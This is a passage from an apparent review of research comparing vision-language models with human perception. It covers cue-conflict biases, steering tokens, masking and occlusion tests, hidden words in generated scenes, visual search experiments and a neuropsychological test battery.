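The researchers then tried to make the models follow a chosen cue. They had GPT-6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, write and refine prompts for each cue using the 16 kinds of object that weren't in the test. For position, a plain question such as "Which option best describes the left half of the image?" brought the bias to nearly 100%. Prompts also worked for objects and text, but had a modest effect on foreground, background and the two frequency ranges, and very little effect on colour channels.

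When asked for the amplitude object, the models mostly gave wrong answers. Averaged over the models, the share of answers naming it rose from 0.3% to 2.2%, while the share naming neither object rose from 4.1% to 28.6%.

Five solved examples in the prompt hardly helped. Gemma-4-12B chose the bottom object about 92% of the time, whether the answers in the examples were the bottom objects or the top ones. When asked what the examples had in common, some models identified the rule "follow the text" in 74 to 100% of their explanations, but none of them followed the text in more than 40% of their valid answers.

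To find out why prompts fail, Gavrikov and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of four models. Each probe was trained to identify the object that each cue indicated, for instance which object was in front and which was behind. They also trained steering tokens for two of the models. These are 32 extra vectors that join the image patches inside the vision encoder and then pass to the language model along with the visual tokens. Training adjusts only these vectors. The results for Qwen3.5-9B are below, along with the best probe accuracy for each conflict across the four models.

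| Target cue | Default bias | With best prompt | With steering tokens | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% | 96–99% |
| Background | 47.1% | 63.2% | 97.3% | 86% |
| Low frequencies | 55.8% | 63.1% | 99.3% | 72% |
| High frequencies | 44.2% | 58.2% | 87.4% | 72% |
| Green | 47.1% | 48.8% | 86.2% | 49% |
| Blue | 20.3% | 29.0% | 29.7% | 49% |
| Amplitude | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 62% |

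Prompts worked for the cues that the probes decoded almost perfectly, and worked poorly for the rest. The researchers conclude that the missing information is a bottleneck, because a prompt can only select from what reaches the language model. This is plausible, but it rests on seven conflicts, and a low probe score can have different causes. The amplitude figure of 62% (chance is about 6%) is an average over both cues, so it could mean that the probe decoded the phase object nearly every time and the amplitude object rarely.

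The explanation fits foreground and background least well. The probes were right up to 86% of the time, and the models usually mentioned both objects in their captions. The models could evidently recognise both, so at least part of the difficulty lies in telling which is in front or in using that information to answer. Larger models were also easier to steer with prompts. When Qwen3.5 was asked for the background, its bias towards it was 56.0% in the smallest model and 72.0% in the largest. The leading proprietary models weren't in the study and may do better.

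The steering tokens show that a frozen model can answer by cues that prompts barely get it to use, and they worked on kinds of object that weren't in their training. They change what the encoder computes, so they don't show that the model's normal visual tokens already contained the unused information. Their training also needed a penalty for naming absent objects, to guard against the problem with the bias formula. With a light penalty, the colour tokens for InternVL3.5-8B reached biases of 90 to 93%, but 12 to 28% of the answers named something that wasn't in the image. A heavier penalty brought the red bias back to 29.4%, about where it started.

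### When a difference from people is a fault

If a photograph of a dog has the word "clock" printed over it, the question "Which option best describes the image?" has no right answer. Gavrikov and colleagues describe biases toward one cue or the other as "neither good nor bad". A model reading the label on a medicine bottle should follow the text, while a robot fetching a cup should pick up the cup regardless of what is written on the bowl next to it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which is about household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average.

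When a model is told which cue to report, an auditor can mark its answer right or wrong rather than only record which cue it prefers. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tell the model either to name the object or to read the text. They show each picture with a conflicting label and with a matching one in the same style and place, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the conflict. Accuracy fell with conflicting cues across the 47 VLMs they tested, and larger models generally handled the conflict better.

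In the November 2026 study, InternVL3.5-8B followed the text in 43.3% of its valid answers by default, more often than people did. With targeted prompts, it followed the text in only 1.6% when asked about the object and in 98.7% when asked about the text, so one sentence in the prompt was enough to correct its default. Gemma-4-12B's default preference for the foreground was within eight points of people's, but when asked for the object in front, it named the one behind in 24% of its valid answers. For a system that has to pick up the nearer of two objects, Gemma's errors are much more worrying, although InternVL's default is further from people's.

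A bias that a prompt could correct can still cause harm, because the person writing the prompt may not expect misleading text. An alternative is to change the encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that intervening on the parts of the encoder involved in this error improves VLMs' answers about images with misleading text. An auditor should also test such a model on ordinary reading, since a change that makes it ignore misleading stickers could make it ignore accurate labels. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which the encoder itself receives the instruction and can produce a vector for either the word or the object in the same image.

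When a model has to predict what people will see, for instance on a roadside poster, the correct answers are the ones people give. Those people need to view the image at the intended size and distance, so answers collected on phones would be a poor standard for the poster.

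## Masking with noise, occluders and overlaid patterns

A masked image has one possible answer, rather than the two of a cue-conflict image, and the mask makes that answer harder to see. Testing an observer at increasing mask strengths gives a psychometric function, and changing the mask's position or pattern shows which parts of the image the observer needs.

Researchers use the word "mask" for four different things.

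- Added noise changes every pixel by a random amount, like the grain in a photograph taken at night.
- An occluder covers part of the image completely and leaves the rest as it was.
- An overlaid pattern mixes something structured, such as stripes or a second scene, with the image.
- In backward masking, a second image follows the first and cuts short the time an observer has to process it.

*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics...* (2025), which compares image encoders with human vision, uses two masks for the same target, a small patch of stripes. One mask is a larger set of stripes with the same spacing, and the other is random noise that covers a wide range of spatial frequencies.

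### Why backward masking doesn't carry over

The human brain keeps processing an image for a short time after it disappears. A mask, which is a burst of noise or a jumble of shapes shown during that time, interrupts the processing. An experimenter can estimate how long recognition takes by varying the delay before the mask.

A VLM has no exposure time, so an experimenter can't vary the delay between target and mask. Basoc, Cosma and Radoi (2026) point out in *Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models* that these models typically encode a single static image in one pass. The tokens of a mask sent as a second image are added to those of the first image and don't replace them, while a mask placed in the same image is an overlay.

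Presenting an image briefly in a video doesn't control how long a model can process it. Software usually passes only some of the frames to the model, so an image that lasts 200 milliseconds either gets sampled and stays available or never reaches the model. An experimenter could limit processing by reducing the model's visual tokens or reading an answer from an early layer, but neither limit converts to milliseconds.

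### Critical-band masking

Critical-band masking began in hearing research. Noise makes a tone hard to hear mainly when the noise contains similar pitches, so around 1940 Harvey Fletcher used narrow bands of noise to find out which pitches interfere with each other. The visual version adds noise in one band of spatial frequencies at a time. If noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer was probably relying on that band.

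*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) is the standard comparison of people and networks. It covers 14 people and 76 image classifiers, and it predates the current generation of VLMs.

1. Turn 1,100 photographs from 16 categories into greyscale images of 224×224 pixels and reduce them to 20% of their original contrast.
2. Add noise from one of seven bands. Each band is an octave wide, which means that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The centres run from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and the noise has four strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
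3. Ask the observer for the category, with no time limit for people, and find the noise strength in each band at which accuracy falls to 50%.
4. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the seven thresholds. Its width shows how wide a range of frequencies the observer uses.

The curve for people was 1.0 octave wide. The networks' curves ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. Noise at very low or very high frequencies therefore impaired the networks but barely affected people. Networks with narrower curves tended to classify cue-conflict images by shape rather than texture.

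The width depends partly on how well an observer tolerates noise overall. Subramanian and colleagues score sensitivity in steps, and each step up means the observer tolerates half as much noise. Suppose an observer scores 2 in its most important band and one step less for each octave on either side. Its score falls to half the peak one octave away in each direction, so its curve is two octaves wide. A second observer that tolerates half as much noise in every band scores one step higher in each. Its score peaks at 3 and halves 1.5 octaves away, so its curve is three octaves wide, although the relative importance of the bands is the same. This could explain some of the networks' extra width.

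The human bandwidth estimate is also about as narrow as this method can measure, because the noise bands were an octave wide. A later conference abstract, *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, reports a human bandwidth of 1.5 octaves.

Newer classifiers fit the pattern less closely. *VFA* (2024) reports that many models have a bandwidth close to that of humans, and that one version of BEiT-V2, which learned partly from CLIP, matches the human curve. Bandwidth predicted accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image better than shape bias did, with a correlation of −0.4 for bandwidth and 0.13 for shape bias.

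There is little evidence for VLMs that answer in text. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses band-limited noise images to measure contrast sensitivity, not which frequencies a model needs to recognise an object. As of December 2026, there appears to be no full comparison between people and current VLMs. Such a comparison would take only 2,900 calls per model if it used 100 images in each of the 2023 design's 29 conditions, including the one without noise.

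Such a test should hold the size of the objects constant. According to the rule for letters that the conference abstract cites, when a letter doubles in size, the best frequency falls by only about 37% rather than half, so people use about 26% more cycles per letter. An experimenter who resizes the images could mistake this kind of shift for a difference between observers.

### Covered photographs and cut-up characters

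People can recognise a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified form of this task by covering photographs with randomly placed circles. Twenty-seven people and 24 models sorted the photographs into 16 categories, with between 7% and 100% of each photograph visible.

Several models did better than people on the covered photographs, most clearly those trained on images with captions. The study calls some of these models VLMs, but they are image classifiers, trained first on captioned images and then on labelled photographs, and they don't answer in text. A model trained on over 100 million images without captions also did better than people, so captions weren't essential.

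The comparison put the human participants at a disadvantage, because they saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a backward mask, while the models had no such limit. The results show that good classifiers need very little of a photograph, but not that people would do worse than the models with unlimited viewing time.

The mistakes differed more than the scores. People and the models trained on captions confused similar things, such as dogs with bears. Many of the other models tended to answer "clock" or "bottle" whatever the photograph showed, probably because the occluding circles share features with these objects and so can add misleading evidence as well as hide parts of the photograph.

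The result for text is the opposite. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters together. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in two and printed the halves on top of each other, so that "hardware" became a red "hard" over a green "ware". Ten native readers read them all correctly. None of the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both now well out of date), read more than about 5% of the idioms or 20% of the English words.

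One of the two English prompts may have made the task harder, because it told the models that the halves were "diagonally fused together" when they lay on top of each other. Accuracy was still higher with this prompt than with a plain question about the text. A useful control would show each coloured half alone. If a model can read "hard" and "ware" on their own, its difficulty lies in separating them when they overlap.

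*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 12 kinds of image in which people have to piece together a whole from incomplete or misleading parts. Gemini-3.5-Flash read 78.1% of Chinese phrases with some strokes covered or removed, while people read 62.9%. When several characters were fused into one, the model read 1.0% of the simpler examples and people again read 62.9%.

Covering some strokes leaves the others in place, so a model can fill in the rest of a familiar phrase. Fusing characters keeps much of the ink but groups it wrongly. This difference probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between the two sets of studies, but not all of it, because all three GPT models in GestaltBench read less than 1% of the phrases with covered strokes.

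### Covering a third of a scene

An occluder can also show which regions an answer depends on. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, tested nine models this way, released between 2017 and 2025, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They took 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames with complicated social situations, and covered about a third of each with a soft-edged black mask in one of three positions.

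People and models described each scene in one sentence. A region counted as important if masking it changed the description a lot. In one frame, people flee a burning town while a woman looks back. With one region masked, both people and models left out the fire and mentioned only a woman looking to the right. Sixty people described the masked scenes, and each saw only one version of a scene, so nobody could remember what was behind the mask.

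The researchers scored how much each of the three masks changed a description and correlated the model's scores with people's. They counted an error when this correlation was more than two standard deviations below the typical correlation between people. Newer models made such errors less often than older ones on film frames, but about as often on everyday photographs. The other errors they counted, such as missing or inventing an object, had almost disappeared.

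However, a correlation over three regions is very noisy. If the two sets of scores were unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation would be above 0.5 or below −0.5 two-thirds of the time. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be due to chance. They were also the least harmful kind. Descriptions with no errors had an average similarity of 0.71 to the best human description, compared with 0.56 for those with a mismatch of regions and 0.41 for those that missed an object. A 3×3 grid of smaller masks would give nine points per scene and a much steadier correlation.

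### Words and objects hidden in a scene

Some image generators can draw a scene whose light and dark areas follow a template. If the template is the word "Faith", the scene might show a park bench under cherry trees, with white ornaments that form the letters when the viewer squints or steps back. The word is in the coarse layout and the scene is mostly in the fine detail, much as in hybrid images that combine two photographs.

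Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, made 112 such images for a benchmark called HC-Bench, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. They asked 11 VLMs what each image showed and whether anything was hidden in it. Accuracy was between 0% and 5.36%. Naming the hidden content in a follow-up question raised the best score only to 10.71%. Worked examples and instructions to zoom out or adjust the contrast hardly helped.

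Then the researchers shrank the images from 512–1,440 pixels to 32–128 pixels, and accuracy rose to 91–100%. The abstract puts accuracy at over 99%, but the average of the reported scores is closer to 98%. Changing the brightness and contrast of one full-size test image mostly failed.

The scores after shrinking are too high to be lucky guesses, since a model had to name the exact word. Scores on the follow-up question are harder to interpret. The right answer was always yes, but LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0%, even though it answers yes to most questions on other benchmarks. Interpreting that score depends on whether a bare yes counted as correct. Every image in HC-Bench has hidden content, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would report a word that isn't there in an ordinary scene.

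GestaltBench repeats the test with more images and somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash. The table gives the best result among 11 models for eight of the benchmark's 12 kinds of image.

| Image | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Word hidden in a scene | 8.4% | 82.9% |
| Phrase hidden in a scene | 17.5% | 88.6% |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| Chinese phrase with strokes covered or removed | 78.1% | 62.9% |
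| Chinese idiom fused into one character, simple | 1.0% | 62.9% |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, complex | 7.7% | 42.9% |
| Animal drawn with text symbols | 47.4% | 68.6% |
| Animal in sparse black and white patches | 88.2% | 71.4% |

Each human figure comes from only 35 answers by seven people, so it could easily be off by 15 points, but the gap for hidden content is far larger. The models failed even though they were told in the prompt that the scene's elements formed letters or an animal and that they should view the image "as if from a distance or while squinting". They had no tools, so they couldn't shrink the image and look again.

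Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.1 averaged 22.3% over the 12 kinds of image and GPT-5.5 averaged 15.6%. On animals drawn with text symbols, GPT-4o scored 47.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.9%. Pu and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens. This may have cut off models that reason at length, although GPT-5.5 did as well as the older GPT models on ordinary animal photographs. All 11 models scored only 74 to 81% on those photographs. Current models can name common animals, so strict scoring or doubtful labels probably lowered every score.

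Basoc and colleagues drew coloured stripes or grids over photographs in eight ways that leave the subject recognisable to most people, especially from a distance. Nine open VLMs named nearly all the animals in clean photographs, but only around half when even the weakest patterns were added. Larger language models hardly improved accuracy. The 61 human participants, who saw each image for three seconds, did much better than the models and lost accuracy more slowly as the patterns became stronger.

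Some of the models' mistakes seem to come from recognizing the pattern. With certain patterns, Qwen3-VL-30B answered with the title of a famous Chinese landscape painting or mentioned Jackson Pollock.

### What the effect of shrinking reveals

Shrinking an image can't add information, because each new pixel is a blend of old ones. If a model reads "Faith" in the small version but not in the large one, the word must also have been in the large version's pixels, and the model must be able to read and name it. The failure on the large image therefore happened somewhere between the pixels and the answer.

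Shrinking an image removes fine detail, but in many models it also reduces the number of visual tokens, so each token covers a larger part of the hidden word. Li and colleagues counted about 1,000 near-identical tokens in large images and about 10 in small ones, and concluded that this repetition obscures the hidden content. But a smaller image has fewer tokens of every kind. If each token covers a 28-pixel square, a 1,024-pixel square image produces about 1,300 tokens and a 128-pixel one about 20, so the number of repeated tokens would have to fall steeply even if repetition did no harm.

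Two results suggest that removing fine detail is often enough to raise accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B resizes every image to 336×336 pixels, so it receives the same number of tokens whatever the image's original size. Its accuracy on hidden text still rose from 0% to 91% when the images were shrunk beforehand. Basoc and colleagues shrank their images and then enlarged them again, which removes detail without changing the final size. Shrinking by a factor of eight before enlarging raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on one of the stronger patterns.

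Blurring barely helped with a pattern of repeating red, green and blue stripes, possibly because the stripes were too wide. Blurring can only remove a mask that is finer than the object behind it. If each stripe is 10 pixels wide, the pattern repeats every 30 pixels, and averaging over blocks of eight pixels leaves it in place.

None of this identifies the stage that loses the word, but a probe could help. If a probe can decode the hidden word from the visual tokens of the full-size image, the encoder has preserved the word and a later stage loses it.

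Software could send a small copy of each image along with the original, which would add few tokens. Letting the model decide whether to shrink an image is less promising. When Basoc and colleagues let GPT-5-mini run code to process the images, its accuracy didn't improve. They conclude that the model doesn't detect when its perception is unreliable. But accuracy stayed just as low when they required it to use the tool, so it evidently also failed to select a helpful operation.

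### Shapes wiped into a fogged mirror

The newest of these tests, *Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026), includes current-generation models. Its images imitate a shape wiped into a fogged mirror. The opening has the outline and some inner edges of one object, such as a guitar, but an unrelated scene is visible through it. The opening lets through 52% of that scene, and the fog around it lets through 0.6%. The set has 14,400 images made from 600 photographs.

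For 500 of the images, people and two VLMs chose the object from the same ten options. The table gives the VLMs' accuracy on the 498 images for which both returned usable answers.

| Image | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Shape alone, black on grey | 79.6% | 92.4% |
| Finished mirror image | 51.6% | 79.3% |

People scored 69.9% on the finished images, which was worse than one model and better than the other. Choosing from ten options is much easier than answering the open questions in HC-Bench and GestaltBench, and GPT-6 Luna ran at a low reasoning setting. The result still makes it doubtful that VLMs as a group are worse than people at seeing one thing in another.

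Vadaei and colleagues also built up the image in stages to find where recognition fails, testing eight image encoders and classifiers rather than the VLMs. DINOv2 recognised 54.2% of the shapes at their place in the mirror, 15.0% after the researchers added fog over plain grey, and 6.5% in the finished image. Most of the loss therefore came before they added a competing scene. The fog stage changes the shape's contrast and colour as well as adding haze, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

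A second comparison kept the fog fixed and changed only what was visible through the opening. SigLIP2 recognised 31.5% of the shapes when the opening contained either a photograph or a phase-scrambled version of it, and 41.5% when it contained a single flat colour. DINOv2 and CLIP showed a similar pattern, but an older ResNet-50 did best with the photograph. For the three stronger encoders, variation inside the opening seems to interfere with recognition whether or not it depicts anything. This is consistent with the benefit of shrinking the image, which removes fine detail.

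DINOv2's encoder keeps some of the lost shape information, but in a form that a probe trained on plain shapes can't use. Such a probe correctly classified 83.2% of new plain shapes from the encoder's vectors, but only 12.2% of finished images. A second probe, trained on finished images, reached 36.4%, where guessing would give 1%. Its training images had the same mirrors and scenes as the test images. In a small test with unfamiliar mirrors and scenes, a similar probe got about 16% right.

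### Choosing a mask

Adding noise to an image can push pixels outside the available brightness range. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.16, the sum exceeds 1 about 38% of the time. The software then clips it, which changes the strength and frequencies of the noise. Reducing the image to 20% contrast around mid-grey keeps every pixel between 0.4 and 0.6 before the noise is added, so clipping affects fewer than 1% of even the brightest pixels. The low-contrast image must also be tested without noise, since a model may already struggle with it.

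The colour and shape of an occluder can suggest an answer, as the circles did with "clock". Showing the mask alone on a blank background reveals what the model tends to name when nothing else is in the image. Using masks of several shapes and colours also helps. Whether an occluder looks like an object in front of the scene matters too. In a demonstration by the psychologist Albert Bregman, scattered fragments of the letter B are hard to read on a white page but easy to read when a visible ink blot covers the gaps. A black mask and a white one can therefore affect people's recognition differently even when they cover the same pixels.

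The share of the image that a mask covers is a poor measure of difficulty. If a bird fills 5% of a photograph, a mask over half the photograph may hide the bird completely or miss it. It is better to report how much of the object is covered, and to make each larger mask cover everything the smaller one does, so that accuracy can't depend on a larger mask exposing part of the object that a smaller one hid.

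Comparing two masks also requires that they do similar damage. To test whether a shape's arrangement matters, Vadaei and colleagues compared each opening with scrambled versions of exactly the same area. Other properties, such as edge length, were harder to match, and only 38 to 72% of the scrambled versions passed their checks, depending on the method. The encoders still favoured the correct shape when compared with only the versions that passed, which makes the result more convincing.

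To compare masks as different as noise and stripes, an auditor can adjust each one until people get 75% of the images right, then test the model at those settings. Human performance sets the match because no pixel measure can equate such different masks. A model that scores 75% with noise and 20% with stripes has a particular problem with stripes. The auditor can also compare the model with an ideal observer, which performs as well as the remaining information allows. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) uses this benchmark. It works best with simple targets in known noise, because nobody can calculate the ideal answer for an arbitrary photograph.

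Tests of hidden content also need scenes with nothing hidden, made by the same generator and shown at the same sizes, and follow-up questions that name the wrong word. If a model reports "Faith" in 95% of the small images that contain it and in 30% of those that don't, shrinking has made it more prone to report words as well as better at reading them.

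## Search displays and simple visual judgements

A search display leaves the target unmasked but places it among other items, called distractors. The experimenter varies the number of items, or set size, and measures how long the observer takes to report whether the target is there. Search times plotted against set size usually form a roughly straight line, whose slope is the time each extra item adds.

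Treisman and Gelade found that extra items hardly slow people down when the target has a unique feature, as a red T does among black Ts, so the slope is close to zero. Psychologists say that such a target "pops out". In a conjunction search, such as looking for a red T among red Ls and black Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, so the observer has to find the item that is both red and a T. In the human data that Wick used for comparison, each extra item in a conjunction search added 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent.

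One explanation for the steeper slope is that people check items one at a time and stop when they find the target. If each check takes t milliseconds, ruling out a target among n items takes n × t. Finding one takes (n + 1)/2 × t on average, so the slope is half as steep when a target is present. The ratio in these data is 2.8 instead of 2. An observer who processes all the items at once with limited capacity can also produce a sloping line, so a slope shows that extra items slow the search but not how the observer searches.

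### The binding problem

The binding problem is how a visual system links the features of each object without mixing them up with those of other objects. An observer could register that a display contains red, black, Ts and Ls and still not know whether any of the Ts is red. People who are rushed or distracted sometimes report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle, an error called an illusory conjunction.

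Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for the same error in GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the models to list the objects in scenes of 10 to 15 coloured shapes and varied how often the objects shared features. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for example, could lead a model to report a yellow X that was not there. The models made the most errors in scenes with many such trios, so the number of objects was not the only cause.

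### Substitutes for reaction time

Instead of reaction time, some researchers plot a model's accuracy against set size, as they would for people who see a display only briefly. Others, like Wick, count reasoning tokens.

In one of Wick's experiments, GPT-5.5 looked for a black T among black Ls. When there was no T, it used about 80 tokens for four letters and 422 for 32. Wick fitted a line to all the trials, including those with 8 and 16 letters, and got a slope of 12.5 tokens per letter, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.0 to 15.0.

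Token counts are an imperfect measure of effort. How much a model writes depends on its training, so the same slope in two models may not reflect the same effort, and neither slope can be converted to milliseconds. Part of a slope may also arise because models write longer descriptions of busier images.

A model can also search without writing anything. Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens on these displays at every set size and got all of them right. Its flat slope could equally reflect pop-out or a search it did not write out. A slope near zero can also mean that a model stopped searching. In the conjunction search, o4-mini, an older reasoning model from OpenAI, had a slope indistinguishable from zero on trials with a target, while its accuracy fell almost to chance. Token counts should therefore be reported with accuracy, and Wick suggests giving every model the same fixed reasoning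 budget.

### What the search experiments found

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, measured how accurately GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B and 90 people performed visual search. The main task was to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors, and name the quarter of the image that contained it. The target was always present, so a bias towards answering "yes" couldn't raise accuracy, and guessing would give 25%. When the target had a unique colour, GPT-4o averaged 85%, and its accuracy didn't fall as the number of digits grew. It did fall when GPT-4o had to find the target by shape, or by shape and colour together.

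Searches by size gave a similar result. GPT-4o located the largest of three target circles 83% of the time, regardless of how many smaller circles surrounded it. For the smallest target, which was only slightly bigger than the distractors, its accuracy averaged 43% and fell as the number of circles grew. Training GPT-4o on 100 or 1,000 examples of the digit search by shape improved its accuracy considerably, even with more distractors than in the training images, but did not make the target pop out.

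In Wick's conjunction experiment, models viewed displays of 4 to 32 letters and answered yes or no to whether each contained a red T. The experiment tested six model configurations: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) used larger displays and far more people. Their 1,250 participants and three models looked for a plain yellow square in flat images or a plain yellow cube in 3D scenes, among 4 to 256 items. Nine conditions varied the colour, shape and surface of the distractors. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B, all light models from Google, and none reasoned before answering.

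The table gives accuracy. Chance is 25% for Burden and colleagues and 50% for the rest.

| Study | Models | Largest display | Target with a unique colour | Target defined by a combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Four leading models of 2024 | 51 items | 100% | About 90% with 5 items, then a steep fall |
| Burden and colleagues | GPT-4o, the best of three | 100 items | 85% at all set sizes | Falls as items are added |
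| Wick | Six configurations | 32 items | 100% | 50% to 98% with 32 items |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three light Google models | 256 items | Above 95% | 50 to 60% in the hardest large displays |

In all of these experiments, a unique colour was easy to find at any set size, while combinations became harder to find as items were added. Conditions that were harder for people were also generally harder for models. Across the 18 pairings of condition and display type in Zhang and colleagues, the models' error rates correlated with people's error rates at 0.82 and with people's response times at 0.91. In Wick's data, GPT-5.5's token counts correlated with human search times at 0.73. Much of this agreement probably comes from the large gap between easy and hard conditions, which many kinds of observer would share.

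The models differed most on crowded conjunction displays. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50% and o4-mini 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% without extended reasoning and 98% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also scored 98%, which is one mistake in 50 displays. Nearly all the errors were misses, so GPT-4o must have answered no to almost every display of this size. The collapse that Campbell and colleagues found in the best models of 2024 has therefore mostly disappeared from frontier models, at least up to 32 items. These experiments don't show whether it returns at 256 items, because Zhang and colleagues tested only light models at that size.

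In one condition, the yellow square appeared among yellow circles and blue squares. Another condition also included blue circles. In a 128-item display with a target, this reduced the number of yellow items from 65 to 43. People found the second version easier, probably because they ignored everything blue. The light models made more errors on it, so they apparently did not use this strategy.

### Ruling out small letters as the cause

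As a control, Wick tested whether GPT-5.5 used its extra tokens to make out small letters. The conjunction displays with 16 and 32 letters were shrunk and enlarged back to their original size, which blurred the strokes that distinguish a T from an L but kept the colours and the layout.

GPT-5.5 used at least as many tokens on the sharp displays as on the mildly blurred ones, and its token use rose only at the strongest blur. This suggests that legibility was not the main factor in token use, since the sharp displays would then have needed the fewest tokens. Both frontier models found the target at every level of blur. The control uses only GPT-5.5's results, because Claude Opus 4.8 used too few tokens for a comparison.

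In Zhang and colleagues' flat displays, the squares were 49 pixels wide at every set size, so shrinking items can't explain the fall in accuracy, although crowding might.

### Reporting that the target is absent

People in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues were more accurate, and usually slower, when the target was absent. The models often defaulted to one answer. With 256 items, they missed at most 9% of the yellow targets among yellow circles and blue squares, but reported a target in more than half of the displays without one. When the distractors were yellow squares with a textured surface, they almost never reported a target that wasn't there, but missed about half of the targets that were present.

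The two searches have similar average error rates, roughly 30% and 25%. But their false-alarm rates are 50% and 1%, which would give d' values of about 1.3 and 2.3. The models could evidently tell plain squares from textured ones better than one would judge from their error rates. The d' values are rough because they come from rates averaged over three models.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the biases to the decision stage, partly because the models' errors hardly depended on where the target was. This lack of dependence is weak evidence, since a failure to bind colour to shape could also be equally common everywhere in the image.

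Wick also found that GPT-5.5's slope in the conjunction search was steeper with a target (4.98 tokens per item) than without one (2.94), the reverse of the human pattern. Wick suggests that the model may put its effort into confirming a target it has found. However, GPT-5.5 followed the human pattern in the search for a black T among black Ls, where the slopes were 3.8 with a target and 12.5 without one.

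Frontier models can fail on simple displays. When Wick showed Claude Opus 4.8 only vertical bars and asked whether there was a tilted one, it wrongly answered yes on 49 of 100 displays. When all the bars were tilted and the question was about a vertical one, it wrongly answered yes four times. GPT-5.5 made no such errors, but it used a median of 241 tokens on the harder task and 69 on the other. People easily spot a tilted bar among vertical ones. The wording of the question changed along with the bars, so it may explain some of the difference.

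### The neuropsychological battery

Neurologists also test stroke patients' judgements of tilt, length and size. Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs used such tests to compare GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with healthy adults. Between August and November 2024, they gave the models 51 tests, 29 from clinical batteries and 22 from the MindSet toolbox. In some tests, the models had to name an object. In others, they had to judge whether two things were the same, choose the picture that matched a target, or decide whether two lines were parallel.

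Published scores from healthy adults were available for 24 tests, and 60 people took the other 27 online. Tangtartharakul and Storrs counted a result as a deficit if it was more than two standard deviations below the human average, a common clinical criterion. Of the 50 tests for which they could calculate this, GPT-4o and Claude each had deficits on 18, and Gemini on 16.

The models did slightly better than people at recognising objects, including objects drawn only as outlines or silhouettes. They did much worse at comparing the lengths of lines, the sizes of circles and the positions of gaps in rings. They named letters and simple shapes as well as people did when the items were apart, but their accuracy fell considerably when the items overlapped. The three models had similar strengths and weaknesses, with correlations above 0.79 between their scores.

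In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Storrs calls this pattern "incredibly rare" in people. A person with these deficits would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty interpreting shapes that usually affects object recognition too.

Some details of the tests may exaggerate the contrast.

- Most of the naming tests used familiar objects, while most of the low-level tests required a comparison. A general difficulty with comparisons could therefore look like poor perception of length or size.
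- In the length and size tests, each line or circle was in a separate image, so the models couldn't compare the two within one picture.
- Eleven tests had only five trials each. If healthy adults averaged 98% on such a test with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single mistake would count as a deficit.
- The same prompt served all eleven of these tests. It told the model that the target drawing was embedded in one of the options, which describes some of the tests poorly.
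- A few tests scored agreement with human preferences. In one, people judge a partly covered shape to be more like the complete shape than like one with a piece cut out. All three models scored below chance, so they systematically preferred the cut-out shape, which is a different way of judging similarity and not necessarily a failure to see.

As of December 2026, no rerun of the battery on newer models appears to have been published. In related tests, the newer Claude models in Watanabe's illusion experiment usually picked the larger side when there was a real difference, but even the best model in GestaltBench read few of the Chinese idioms whose characters had been fused into one. Models may have improved more at judging length than at separating overlapping shapes, though neither test replaces the original ones.

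### Seeing, binding or reporting

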